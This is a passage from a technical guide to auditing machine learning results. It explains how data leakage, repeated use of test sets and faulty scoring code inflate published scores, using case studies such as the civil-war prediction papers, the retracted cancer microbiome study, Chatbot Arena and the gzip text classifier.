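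Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, did the experiment with real measurements and shuffled labels. They used 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 from tumours and 22 normal, with the activity of 2,000 genes measured in each. They shuffled the labels at random 20 times, so that the genes could not predict them, and each time ran a program that discards the least useful genes step by step. When the program chose genes using all 62 samples, the average cross-validated error was close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. When they repeated the choice of genes within each round of cross-validation, the error was between 40% and 45%. Guessing "tumour" and "normal" at random in the proportion 40 to 22 would give a similar error of 46%.

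With the true labels, the error rate was understated by less, but still materially. A simple classifier using three genes had a cross-validated error of 6.5% on the colon samples, but a realistic figure was about 15% once the genes were selected inside the cross-validation. On 72 leukaemia samples, the error went from zero to about 5%. Another team had already published the same 6.5% and zero, so both results were reproducible even though they were too low. The leukaemia figure changed less because the two types of leukaemia are easier to tell apart, which leaves less room to understate the error.

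*Gene selection and classification of microarray data using random forest* describes the correct order of steps for one of its methods. In each of ten rounds, the researchers rank the genes without the held-out samples, then predict those samples using different numbers of top-ranked genes. Choosing the number of genes with the lowest error would be selection on the test set, so a fair final score needs samples that were not used to make that choice.

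### Missing values that contained the answer

Filling each missing value with the average of its column is usually about as harmless as scaling. More elaborate programs predict each missing value from the other columns. If those columns include the answer and the table includes the test cases, the program uses each test case's own answer to fill in that case's missing values. A model can then recover the answer from the filled-in values.

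Kapoor and Narayanan's Princeton University preprint includes a simulation of this. They generated 1,000 cases of war and 1,000 of peace with a single input, a random number that was on average one standard deviation higher for war. They deleted some of the input values, filled the gaps in both halves of the data together, then trained a model on one half and tested it on the other. With nothing missing, the best possible accuracy is 69%. With 95% of the values missing, the model would have to guess on almost every case, and a correctly measured accuracy would be about 51%. Instead, the measured accuracy went up as they deleted more data.

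They built the simulation to explain a real result. Political scientists had started to predict civil wars with complex models such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Several papers reported that these models did far better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on predicting civil war that tested their models on separate data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models were better, and only those four had errors. All four appeared in leading political science journals.

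The first was by Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues (2016), who filled in the missing values in their training and test data together, with the outcome among the columns. More than 95% of the values in the test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 inputs had no values there. The paper did not mention this. The model was therefore tested almost entirely on values that a program had estimated using the outcomes. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Yu Wang (2019) then reused the filled-in training data for both training and testing. In the original version of those data, 17% of the values were missing. Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) instead used illegitimate features, the mistake described in the previous section, including the number of civil wars in progress and the estimated length of the war.

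| Paper | Score | Best complex model, published and corrected | Best logistic regression, published and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94, 0.64 | 0.90, 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91, 0.75 | 0.77, 0.79 |
| Yu Wang | AUC | 0.94, 0.82 | 0.80, 0.81 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | Accuracy | 0.990, 0.974 | 0.987, 0.972 |

After correction, only Wang's complex model still had a visible lead in AUC, and that lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. When Kapoor and Narayanan also replaced Wang's cross-validation with a split by date, logistic regression came out ahead, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.77 for the best complex model. In the fourth paper, a rule that predicts last year's outcome is right 97.5% of the time, at least as often as any of the corrected models.

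Some of the corrected scores are less reliable than others. For the first paper, Kapoor and Narayanan had to fill in missing values with a different program, because the original one cannot handle a column with no values. Some of the fall from 0.94 to 0.64 may be due to that change. They also say they don't endorse measuring performance on a test set with 95% of its values missing. These problems make 0.64 a poor replacement target, though the 0.94 can still safely be rejected.

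The leak helped complex models more than logistic regression because of the values the program filled in. One important input was agricultural exports as a share of a country's economy. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped a good deal. The filled-in values did not overlap at all, and those for peace fell within a narrow range. A random forest can learn that a value within a certain range means peace, whereas logistic regression can only learn that higher values make war more likely, or less likely. An auditor can make the same comparison with any dataset by plotting the filled-in values for each class next to the observed ones.

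The error was hard to find by other means. Two published critiques of the first paper missed it, and it was still in the revised code released in reply. The two papers that reused the data could have got the wrong answer even with flawless scripts. Comparing the file with its original source would have given reason to suspect the error, because 777 rows labelled as peace in the filled-in version have no outcome in the original.

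### Synthetic cases made before the split

When one class is rare, developers often add artificial cases of it so that a model can't do well in training by ignoring that class. The usual method, SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique), takes a real case of the rare class, finds another with similar measurements, and creates a new case at a random point on the line between them.

If the developers add synthetic cases before splitting the data, some test cases will be near-copies of training cases, because one was generated from the other. The test set will also no longer have the real proportions of the two classes. The developers can avoid both problems by splitting first and adding synthetic cases only to the training set.

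This problem can be severe in research on predicting preterm birth, some of which uses the electrical activity of the uterus, recorded through the mother's skin weeks before delivery. *Combination of Feature Selection and Resampling Methods to Predict Preterm Birth* uses 326 such recordings, 51 from pregnancies that ended early and 275 from ones that went to term. To balance these classes, SMOTE has to create 224 artificial preterm cases. If it does this before the data are split, about four in five preterm cases in the test data would be artificial. In ten-fold cross-validation, both of the real cases used to make an artificial test case would be in the training data about 81% of the time, and at least one would be there 99% of the time. A model that does little more than recognise near-copies would then get an excellent score.

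Vandewiele and colleagues reviewed this literature in 2021, and the survey in the Princeton University preprint credits them with finding pitfalls in 21 of 24 papers, including faults other than oversampling too early. According to the later study too, papers that applied SMOTE before splitting overestimated how well their models would perform on new pregnancies. Its researchers split the data first and still reported an AUC of about 0.94, which is lower than most of the earlier results but higher than Vandewiele and colleagues got when they split before oversampling. That figure also calls for some caution, because there are only 51 preterm cases and the researchers used a validation set to help choose the inputs. It is a fair estimate only if it comes from recordings that had no part in that choice.

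### Normalisation that wrote the labels into the data

In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that tumours contain distinctive mixtures of microbes. They searched 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas for DNA from bacteria and viruses, and trained models to recognise each type of cancer from the microbes alone. Most models were between 95% and 100% accurate. Some worked on blood samples, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer.

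Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because the models relied on microbes that made no sense in people, including some known only from the ocean or from extreme environments. They found two major errors. The first was that Poore and colleagues had counted millions of pieces of human DNA as bacterial. Many published bacterial genomes contain stretches of human DNA by mistake, and Poore and colleagues had compared their samples with a database that included such genomes but not the human one. In bladder cancer, their average for *Streptococcus* was 560,000 pieces of DNA per sample, and the recount found 36.

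The second error was in the preprocessing. Laboratories prepare and sequence samples differently, so Poore and colleagues normalised the counts, adjusting them to make samples from different laboratories comparable. They used a supervised method, which is designed to remove differences between laboratories while keeping differences of interest, such as those between cancers. The user has to specify which differences to keep, and this is one way the labels can get into the data.

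For the virus *Hepandensovirus*, for example, every sample but one had a raw count of zero, so the raw counts could not distinguish one cancer from another. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples from one rare cancer of the adrenal gland had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. A model could find 90% of these cancers by selecting samples with a low value, with 77 false alarms among more than 17,000 samples. In one version of the dataset, the model for this cancer gave the virus more weight than any other microbe.

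Gihawi and colleagues then tested the whole procedure on data that contained no information. They selected 12,803 tumours and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero, took the normalised values for the same entries, and ran the original paper's code on them. For the typical cancer, the models still found 94% of cases (sensitivity) and correctly ruled out 90% of the other tumours (specificity). For 14 of the 32 cancers, the score was at least as good as the published one. Since the raw data were all zeros, the signal must have come from the normalisation. Gihawi and colleagues don't know exactly where the normalisation went wrong, but they suggest that the supervised method may have leaked the labels.

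The criticism led to the paper's retraction, according to *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, a review of the field. By then, at least a dozen other studies had published findings based on the downloaded counts, according to *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, which recounted the microbes in 5,734 samples. As with the civil war data, the leak could remain even if a later team split the data correctly.

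*Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, by the same team as the retracted 2020 paper, defends the broader conclusion that cancers differ in their microbes. It cites work by independent laboratories, including one study with strict controls for contamination. The conclusion may be right for some cancers, but that would not make the 2020 scores correct, because a score for detecting a real difference can still be wrong. Anyone choosing targets for an agent should leave out the retracted paper's scores and those of the studies that reused its data.

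### Which steps matter

These cases all involve severe leaks, so they don't show how much an ordinary mistake in the order of steps matters. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, measured this by deliberately making several mistakes. They used brain scans from four large studies of children and young people, and predicted each person's age, attention problems and reasoning test score from the strength of connections between brain regions. Their model used only the 5% of connections most closely related to what it was predicting. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and true values, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

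The main results come from a study with about 400 to 600 participants, depending on the measure. The table compares the correct procedure with two versions in which one step used all the data. Covariate regression removes the influence of nuisance factors, such as head movement in the scanner.

| Prediction | Correct order | Connections chosen on all data | Covariate regression on all data |
|---|---|---|---|
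| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 | −0.05 |

Leaky feature selection made a model that could not predict attention problems seem moderately good. It barely changed the score for age, which the scans predict well anyway. The largest of the four studies, with nearly 8,000 participants, was the least affected. In the noise example and the gene data, too, scores were inflated most when there were few cases and little real signal.

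Correcting for differences between scanning sites using all the data changed the correlation by at most 0.01. This was the step in the study most similar to scaling, and the result supports the view that such steps usually do little harm. Covariate regression fitted to all the data lowered the scores. A reward for matching the published result could therefore penalise an agent that did the regression correctly and scored higher than the paper.

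Leakage can change a model even when it barely changes the score. Rosenblatt and colleagues also compared the weights the models gave each connection. With leaky feature selection, these weights had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.72 with those of the correct model, depending on the dataset and what was being predicted. If a paper names the brain connections that predict age, for example, that finding may be wrong even if the score is nearly right.

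Scaling a reasonably large dataset before splitting it usually matters little, and an auditor who rejected every paper that did so would throw away many sound results. The order matters much more for feature selection when there are many features and few cases, because selecting features before the split can then produce an impressive score even when the data contain no real signal. It also matters for any step that uses the test answers, as in the civil war and cancer papers.

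Small datasets need more care, even with the milder steps. When Rosenblatt and colleagues cut one of their studies to 100 participants, correcting for site before the split changed the reasoning score by between −0.13 and +0.06 in individual runs. These changes largely cancel out over many runs, but a paper often reports only one. If a reproduction must come within 0.02 of the published score, a leak with little effect on average can still prevent a leak-free run from matching it.

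An independent result on the same problem can show which papers to check first. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* describes a public challenge to detect autism from brain scans, in which entrants could not see the test data. The best entries had an AUC of about 0.80, which fell to 0.72 at a new site. Some published studies that added questionnaire data report accuracies of 95% to 100%. The questionnaires may explain part of the gap, since they can overlap with the diagnosis itself, but the rest needs explaining before anyone relies on these scores.

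If the code and raw data are available, the auditor can usually find out whether a step leaked information by moving it inside the cross-validation and running everything again. If nothing else changes, the difference between the two scores estimates how much that step inflated the result. With a small dataset, repeating both versions over many random splits helps avoid mistaking a chance difference for a leak.

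## Checking how often the test set was used to choose the result

A paper can pass all the checks so far and still report a score that is too high because its developers used the test set to choose which result to report, even if they didn't intend to mislead anyone. They may pick the best of several versions, as in the example of the hospital's twenty classifiers, or save a copy of the model after every pass through the training data and report the copy that tested best. They may also run the same program with five random seeds (the numbers that fix its random choices) and report the best run, or try six ideas and write a paper about the one that worked.

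### How much of the best score is luck

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a share p of all the cases it could be given, and its developers test it on n of them. The test score will typically differ from p by about one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n). With a true accuracy of 80% and 1,000 test cases, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.26 percentage points.

Suppose the developers test k candidates, all with a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, and publish the highest score. The scores roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around 80%. On average, the highest of k normal draws is above the mean by 0.56 standard errors for two draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With a standard error of 1.26 points, the best of 20 candidates will therefore score about 2.4 points too high on average. With 10,000 test cases, the standard error falls to 0.4 points and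 the best of 20 scores only about 0.75 points too high.

The table gives the average excess in points for other cases, again with a true accuracy of 80%.

| Candidates tested | 200 test cases | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 4.1 | 1.30 |

The size of the test set usually matters more than the number of candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 less than doubles the excess, while going from 10,000 test cases to 200 multiplies it by seven. An auditor who knows the number of test cases and can roughly guess the number of candidates can quickly tell whether luck could explain a paper's lead over earlier work.

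These figures are too high for most real papers, because candidates tested on the same cases tend to get the same ones wrong. Two equally accurate candidates differ in score only because of cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. At 80% accuracy, independent candidates would differ in this way on 32% of cases. If each pair differs on only 8%, the excess for the best of 20 candidates falls from 2.4 points to 1.2. When each pair differs on a share d of the cases, the standard error in the calculation becomes √(d/2n). An auditor who has the candidates' saved predictions can measure d directly.

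Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, compared a calculation of this kind with a measurement. Their program, Orcetra, automatically tries many models on a dataset, and they let it choose among them by test score. They calculated that this could add as much as 1.30 points of accuracy, but measured only 0.27. They attributed the difference mainly to the shared test cases. Their formula also contributed because it used √(2 ln k) as the multiplier, which gives 2.45 for 20 candidates instead of 1.87.

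Candidates also differ in true quality, so the one with the highest test score tends to be better than a typical candidate, and less of its lead is luck. The gap between their scores therefore overstates how much choosing by test score inflates the result. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), choosing the best of ten models by test score gave an AUC about 0.04 higher than choosing one at random, but part of that gain reflects a real difference in quality.

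The calculation covers developers who pick one candidate from a list. If they use test results to build the next candidate, the inflation can be far larger. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using 20,000 artificial cases, half for training and half for testing. Each case had 10,000 random inputs and a random label, so any classifier's true accuracy was 50%. A simulated analyst kept the inputs that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then let the 500 with the strongest correlations vote on each case. The resulting classifier had a test accuracy of over 63%.

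With 10,000 test cases, the best of a million independent guessing programs would score only about 52.4% on average. The analyst scored much higher because voting combined 500 slight leanings that arose by chance, as in the pure-noise example. A developer who reads the test score after every change and keeps the changes that help does something similar, though usually with far fewer changes.

### When a whole field uses the same test set

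Selection on the test set can also happen across teams. Hundreds of teams test on the same popular benchmarks for years, so even a team that uses the test set only once builds on methods that earlier teams kept because they did well on it. An audit of one paper can't detect this. The only direct check is to collect new test cases and see whether the methods score as well on them.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made new test sets for two of the most heavily used image benchmarks, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took the new images from the same sources as the originals and followed the original labelling instructions. They then used the new sets to test models from about a decade of research.

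| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy on old test set | Accuracy on new test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model tested | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model tested | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Recht and colleagues concluded that years of test set reuse explained little of these drops, though later writers sometimes cite the drops as a result of it. They divide the drop into three parts: overfitting to the old test cases through repeated selection, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and chance. The new test sets are too large for chance to explain drops of this size.

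To separate the other two, they compared models. The ranking barely changed on the new test set, and better models lost less accuracy. Each extra point on the old test set went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet. If selection on the old test set had produced much of the progress, newer models would have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, had already seen the same pattern in a smaller study.

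Recht and colleagues therefore think the new images are slightly harder. For ImageNet, paid workers had looked at candidate images and selected those that showed a given object. The team made three new test sets from one pool of candidates. The sets differed in how often workers had selected their images. Compared with the old test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third. All three had correct labels, so small differences in how people choose images can change scores by as much as the whole drop. The experiment doesn't fully explain the drop, though, because the lowest-scoring set best matched the original in how often workers selected its images. Recht and colleagues also say they can't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's new score by about the same amount.

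Machine learning competitions on Kaggle offer a cleaner test. Kaggle randomly divides each competition's test cases into a public and a private part. Entrants see their public score after every submission, but their private score only when the competition ends. Because the division is random, neither part should be harder than the other, so if entrants overfit the public part, their private scores should be lower.

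*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, the largest of which had more than 35,000 submissions. In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference was within two points, and either part was about as likely to have the higher score. The top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, showed some signs of it, but the effect was typically under one point. A few competitions had larger gaps. One had a public test set of only 90 cases, another had drawn about 4,000 cases from just seven people, and a third had not divided its cases at random. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test cases as a reasonable minimum to protect against this kind of overfitting.

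These results may be mild partly because competing models are so alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that modern image classifiers agree on most images, which lets researchers reuse a test set for longer before overfitting it. When models make similar predictions, their scores differ less by chance, so the best score among 20 of them owes less to luck.

A benchmark can also rank methods correctly while its scores are too high. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models and found almost the same ranking whether they tuned every model on the test set or on a validation set. That is reassuring for someone choosing between methods, provided the methods' developers all tuned in the same way. But tuning on the test set raised all the scores, so the finding is less helpful when the goal is for an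 agent to match a particular score.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena scores and ranks language models using votes from visitors, who ask a question and pick the better of two anonymous models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4.

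To see how much this could raise a score by luck, they submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about ±20 points, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. The best of 27 equally good versions, each measured this imprecisely, would on average score about 20 points too high. The versions' errors are close to independent because each version receives its own votes, unlike candidates tested on the same cases.

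The paper's simulations suggest larger gains, but the numbers conflict. The text gives about 50 points for 20 versions, while a summary box gives about 100 points for ten. The simulated versions also differ in true quality, so part of the gain comes from publishing a better model. The paper discloses that some of its authors work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

The site's operators replied that they publish only the score of the version a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected on his blog that companies can still choose to release the version with the highest score. The operators also disputed that submitting several versions automatically gives an advantage, according to the news site The Decoder.

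A longer reply, LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, makes a better argument, that selection bias disappears quickly because visitors keep voting after release. The new votes are free of selection, but they dilute the lucky ones only gradually. If a company chose a version based on its first 2,000 votes, the combined score after another 2,000 would still contain about half the luck. The bias is also largest at launch, when a new score gets the most attention. For companies that had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. It also promised to state openly that every company may test several versions.

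### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to make every choice on a validation set and then use the test set once. Before the final test, developers can retrain the chosen model on the training and validation sets together, so the validation data still contributes to training. The remedy is harder to follow when the score is disappointing, because the team has to publish it or collect new test data. Improving the model and testing it again on the same data would turn the test set into another validation set. Benchmark organisers can help by keeping the test labels private and limiting submissions.

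Developers with a small dataset may prefer cross-validation to a single test set. But if they use it to choose between settings and then report the chosen setting's score, they have again published the best of several scores. Nested cross-validation avoids this by running one cross-validation inside another.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 scans and wants to choose between 20 settings. The developers divide the scans into five equal parts and put one aside. They use ordinary five-fold cross-validation on the other 800 scans to find the best setting, then train a model with that setting on all 800 and test it on the 200 they put aside. They repeat this with each of the other parts set aside, and average the five test scores. They never test a model on scans they used to choose its setting.

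This takes 5 × (5 × 20 + 1), or 505, rounds of training, compared with 100 for ordinary cross-validation, which rules it out for models that take days to train. The five rounds may choose different settings, so the score describes the whole procedure of choosing and training. To get a model they can use, the developers have to run the selection once more on all 1,000 scans. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that nested cross-validation adds little when the method is fixed in advance and there is a large, untouched test set. It also doesn't protect a team that looks at the final score, changes the list of settings and runs everything again.

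Dwork and colleagues designed a way to reuse a test set, or holdout set, many times without overfitting to it. The analyst has the training set but can access the holdout set only through a program called Thresholdout. The program's operator chooses a threshold (such as four points), an amount of random noise, and a limit on how many times the program may reveal overfitting.

1. The analyst submits a classifier, and the program computes its accuracy on both sets.
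2. If the two accuracies differ by less than the threshold, adjusted by a little random noise, the program returns the training accuracy.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

For example, if a classifier scores 91% on the training set and 89% on the holdout set, the program reports 91%. If it scores 97% and 88%, the program reports 88% with a little random noise added. In the first case the analyst learns only that the two accuracies are close, and in the second the noise hides small chance differences between classifiers. The analyst therefore learns too little about individual holdout cases to tune a classifier to them. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of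 the holdout set, as long as few enough of them reveal overfitting.

When they repeated their experiment on random data with this program, the analyst no longer overfitted the holdout set. When they made 20 of the inputs weakly related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. But the program's answers could be wrong by up to the threshold of four points, and many machine learning papers claim improvements of less than one point. The experiment also used looser settings than the proof requires.

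Large neural networks often get nearly every training case right, so almost every question would exceed the threshold and use up the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that another estimate of accuracy can replace the training score, and a validation score would be a natural choice. Even then, somebody independent has to run the program and keep the data away from the analysts.

### Traces in the paper and the code

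Some papers state that they used the test set to choose their result. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) quotes an example from Liu and Szirányi's paper on rescue-drone gestures, which kept the weights "with the highest test accuracy". This is a problem with their score of more than 99%, in addition to the likely overlap of people between the training and test sets.

More often the evidence is in the code. An auditor can find the line that computes the test score and see how the program uses it. Printing the score after each pass is harmless if nobody acts on it. If the program uses the score to save the best model, stop training or pick settings, the published value is the best of several. The name of a dataset can mislead an auditor, because researchers usually report ImageNet results on its validation set, as the organisers withheld the labels of the official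 test set. Fregonara and colleagues point out that PyTorch's official ImageNet example keeps the copy of the model that does best on this validation set, and that the published code for three well-known image models calls it the "test" set. The set has 50,000 images, so choosing the best of 20 equally good models with 80% accuracy would raise the score by at most about 0.3 points. Choosing a model this way therefore matters much less on ImageNet than it would on a small medical dataset.

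Other signs are weaker. A paper may report carefully tuned settings but describe only a training set and a test set, so the tuning may have used the test set. It may give a single score without reporting how much scores vary between runs, or its code may contain an unexplained seed or an odd training length, such as 137 passes over the data. The auditor can test for a lucky seed by running the code with ten new ones. A fair single run would beat all ten only about one time in eleven, so a published score above all of them is suspicious, though not proof.

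To find out whether the chosen settings just happened to do well on these particular test cases, the auditor needs new test cases or has to repeat the choice of settings on a validation set. Rerunning with new seeds isn't enough, because most of the chance advantage recurs on every run with the same settings and the same test set.

Readers who have only the results may also be unable to see that the test set was used for selection. Orcetra appeared to beat two established programs on 57% of 513 datasets, too consistently to be plausibly explained by chance. But the test set had guided its search every time, and a statistical test can't distinguish a consistent bias from a real advantage. The repository contained code for making a validation set, but the search never used it. When Zhang and Zhao corrected the comparison on a sample of the datasets, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59% to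 34%. Selection on the test set accounted for only about five points of that fall, and most of the rest was because Orcetra had used more computing time than the other programs.

An outsider could have found that error because the published code did the selecting. When researchers do the selecting themselves, the published code may show no sign of it. A researcher runs a script, looks at the test score, changes a line and runs it again, leaving only the last version in the repository. Each run may even have used a validation set correctly. The auditor can ask the authors how many versions they tested and whether they kept logs of the abandoned runs, but many teams never recorded this. Zhang and Zhao had not logged the number of candidates in their own original runs and had to estimate it.

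## Checking the code that computes the score

After a model makes its predictions on the test set, a program uses them to compute the score that the paper reports. If that program has a bug or computes a different metric from the one the paper names, the score can be wrong even when the data and the model are sound. Teams often copy scoring code from one another, so one mistake can affect many papers.

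| Fault | What the code does | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | Ranks the right answer above wrong ones with the same score | Looks too good |
| Unequal batches | Averages the scores of large and small batches as if they were the same size | Either way |
| Dropped cases | Leaves out test cases that crash or don't fill a batch | Too good if the missing cases are hard |
| Metric package | Applies default settings that change what the package measures | Either way |
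| Image handling | Resizes or compresses images before comparing them | Either way |
| Near misses | Counts a partly right answer as fully right | Looks too good |

### Ties counted as wins

A knowledge graph is a database of facts such as "Paris, capital of, France". To test a model that fills in missing facts, researchers hide one item in a fact, have the model score every possible replacement, and note where the right one ranks. They usually summarize the results with the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank. It is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

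The popular benchmark FB15k-237 has 14,541 candidate answers. Suppose a broken model gives them all the same score. If the code puts the right answer ahead of the candidates tied with it, the right answer always ranks first and the mean reciprocal rank is a perfect 1.0. If the code orders tied candidates at random, the right answer is equally likely to land at any rank, and the expected mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/14,541)/14,541, or about 0.0007.

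*A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) reported this fault in published work. Sun, Vashishth and colleagues were suspicious because some new neural networks did very well on one benchmark and poorly on another. ConvKB, for example, scored 22% higher than the older ConvE on FB15k-237 but 42% lower on a second benchmark. On one test question, they found 8,520 wrong candidates with exactly the same score as the right answer. On average, 125 wrong candidates tied with the right answer for ConvKB and 197 for CapsE, a similar network, but almost none did for ConvE. ConvKB and CapsE turned about 90% of their internal values into zeros, which gave many candidates the same score, and their evaluation code then put the right answer first among those tied.

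| Model | Published mean reciprocal rank | With ties in random order |
|---|---|---|
| ConvE | 0.325 | 0.324 |
| ConvKB | 0.396 | 0.243 |
| CapsE | 0.523 | 0.150 |
| KBAT | 0.518 | 0.157 |

After correction, ConvE beat all three networks that had seemed to overtake it. KBAT's score fell because its code had leaked test facts into training. Once Sun and colleagues fixed the leak, the way of breaking ties made no difference to KBAT's score. They recommend ordering tied candidates at random, because someone using the model would have to pick among them blindly. Placing the right answer last would be too harsh, and would give ConvKB only 0.130. *MLMLM* (2020) followed the recommendation for its own method, which had no problem with ties, and compared it only with results obtained in a similar way.

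A text classifier that became briefly famous in 2023 had a similar fault. *"Low-Resource" Text Classification* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proposed sorting texts with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. Two similar texts compress together into less space than two dissimilar ones, so gzip can measure how close a new text is to each training text. The classifier assigns the new text the label of its closest matches. According to the paper, it beat BERT, a well-known language model, on five datasets that differed from BERT's training data, including four in languages with little available data.

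The classifier looked at the two nearest training texts, which often have different labels. Ken Schutte noticed that when the labels differed, the scoring code marked the answer correct if either one was right. In *gzip knn*, Sinai (2023) calculated the effect on 7,600 news headlines. Both neighbours had the right label for 6,003 of them. The neighbours disagreed on another 1,253, and one of the two was right in 1,117 of those cases. Counting all 1,117 as correct gives a total of 7,120, or 93.7%, which is the published value. Picking one of the two labels at random would get about half of the 1,117 right and lower the accuracy to 86.3%. That moves the method from third to eleventh place among the 14 in the paper's comparison.

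The size of the error depends on how often the neighbours disagree. In *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*, a public rewrite of the code, scoring either label as correct adds 13.7 points on Yahoo Answers and 2.8 points on DBpedia, compared with using only the nearest text. In *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, Opitz (2023) reran the method on the four languages, three of which are shown in the table.

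| Language | BERT | gzip, either label counts | gzip, random choice | gzip, nearest text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 0.838 | 0.891 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Kirundi | 0.879 | 0.905 | 0.807 | 0.858 |
| Swahili | 0.897 | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.850 |

With either correction, BERT scores higher in all three languages, though only slightly in Kinyarwanda. For the fourth language, Filipino, the training and test data appear to have been identical, presumably because of a fault in loading the files, so that score is meaningless. Sinai reports that the paper's authors defended their way of scoring. Top-2 accuracy, which allows two guesses, is a legitimate measure, but the other methods in the comparison had only one guess.

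### Unequal batches and missing cases

Programs usually process test cases in batches, because a whole test set may not fit in memory. Suppose a test set has 210 cases, split into batches of 100, 100 and 10. The model gets 80% right in each of the first two batches and 20% in the last. It got 80 + 80 + 2 = 162 cases right out of 210, so its accuracy is 77%. A program that averages the three percentages prints 60%, because it counts each case in the small batch ten times as much as a case in the other two. If the model had got all ten cases in the last batch right, the same bug would have raised the score from 81% to 87%.

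Some programs avoid small batches by discarding the last one, which causes a different error. *TFB* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for forecasting methods, reports this error in the published code of several well-known methods. Its example is ETTh2, a dataset whose test series has 2,880 time steps. Each forecast covers 336 steps, so it can start at 2,545 points, each of which is a test case. The program drops the last 17 cases with batches of 32, and the last 497, nearly a fifth of the test set, with batches of 512.

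The table gives the forecast error of three methods when the code drops the last incomplete batch. Lower is better.

| Batch size | Cases dropped | PatchTST | FEDformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4120 | 0.4874 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4084 | 0.4831 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4022 | 0.4726 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.3736 | 0.4251 |

Batch size should not affect a trained model's accuracy, yet changing it here reduces PatchTST's measured error by 17% and changes which method ranks first, from FEDformer when the program scores every case to PatchTST with batches of 64 or more. The dropped cases are the last in the series, and they are hard to predict. If the scores are plain averages over cases, PatchTST's error on the 497 dropped cases was about 0.72, twice its error on the rest.

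Qiu and colleagues built a pipeline that evaluates all methods in the same way, and they object to dropping cases unless every method does it. Using the same batch size for every method would make the comparison fair, but the score would still leave out the end of the test period. The hospital's script that skipped 20 crashed scans had the same fault, except that here nothing crashes and no error message appears.

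### Packages that measure something else

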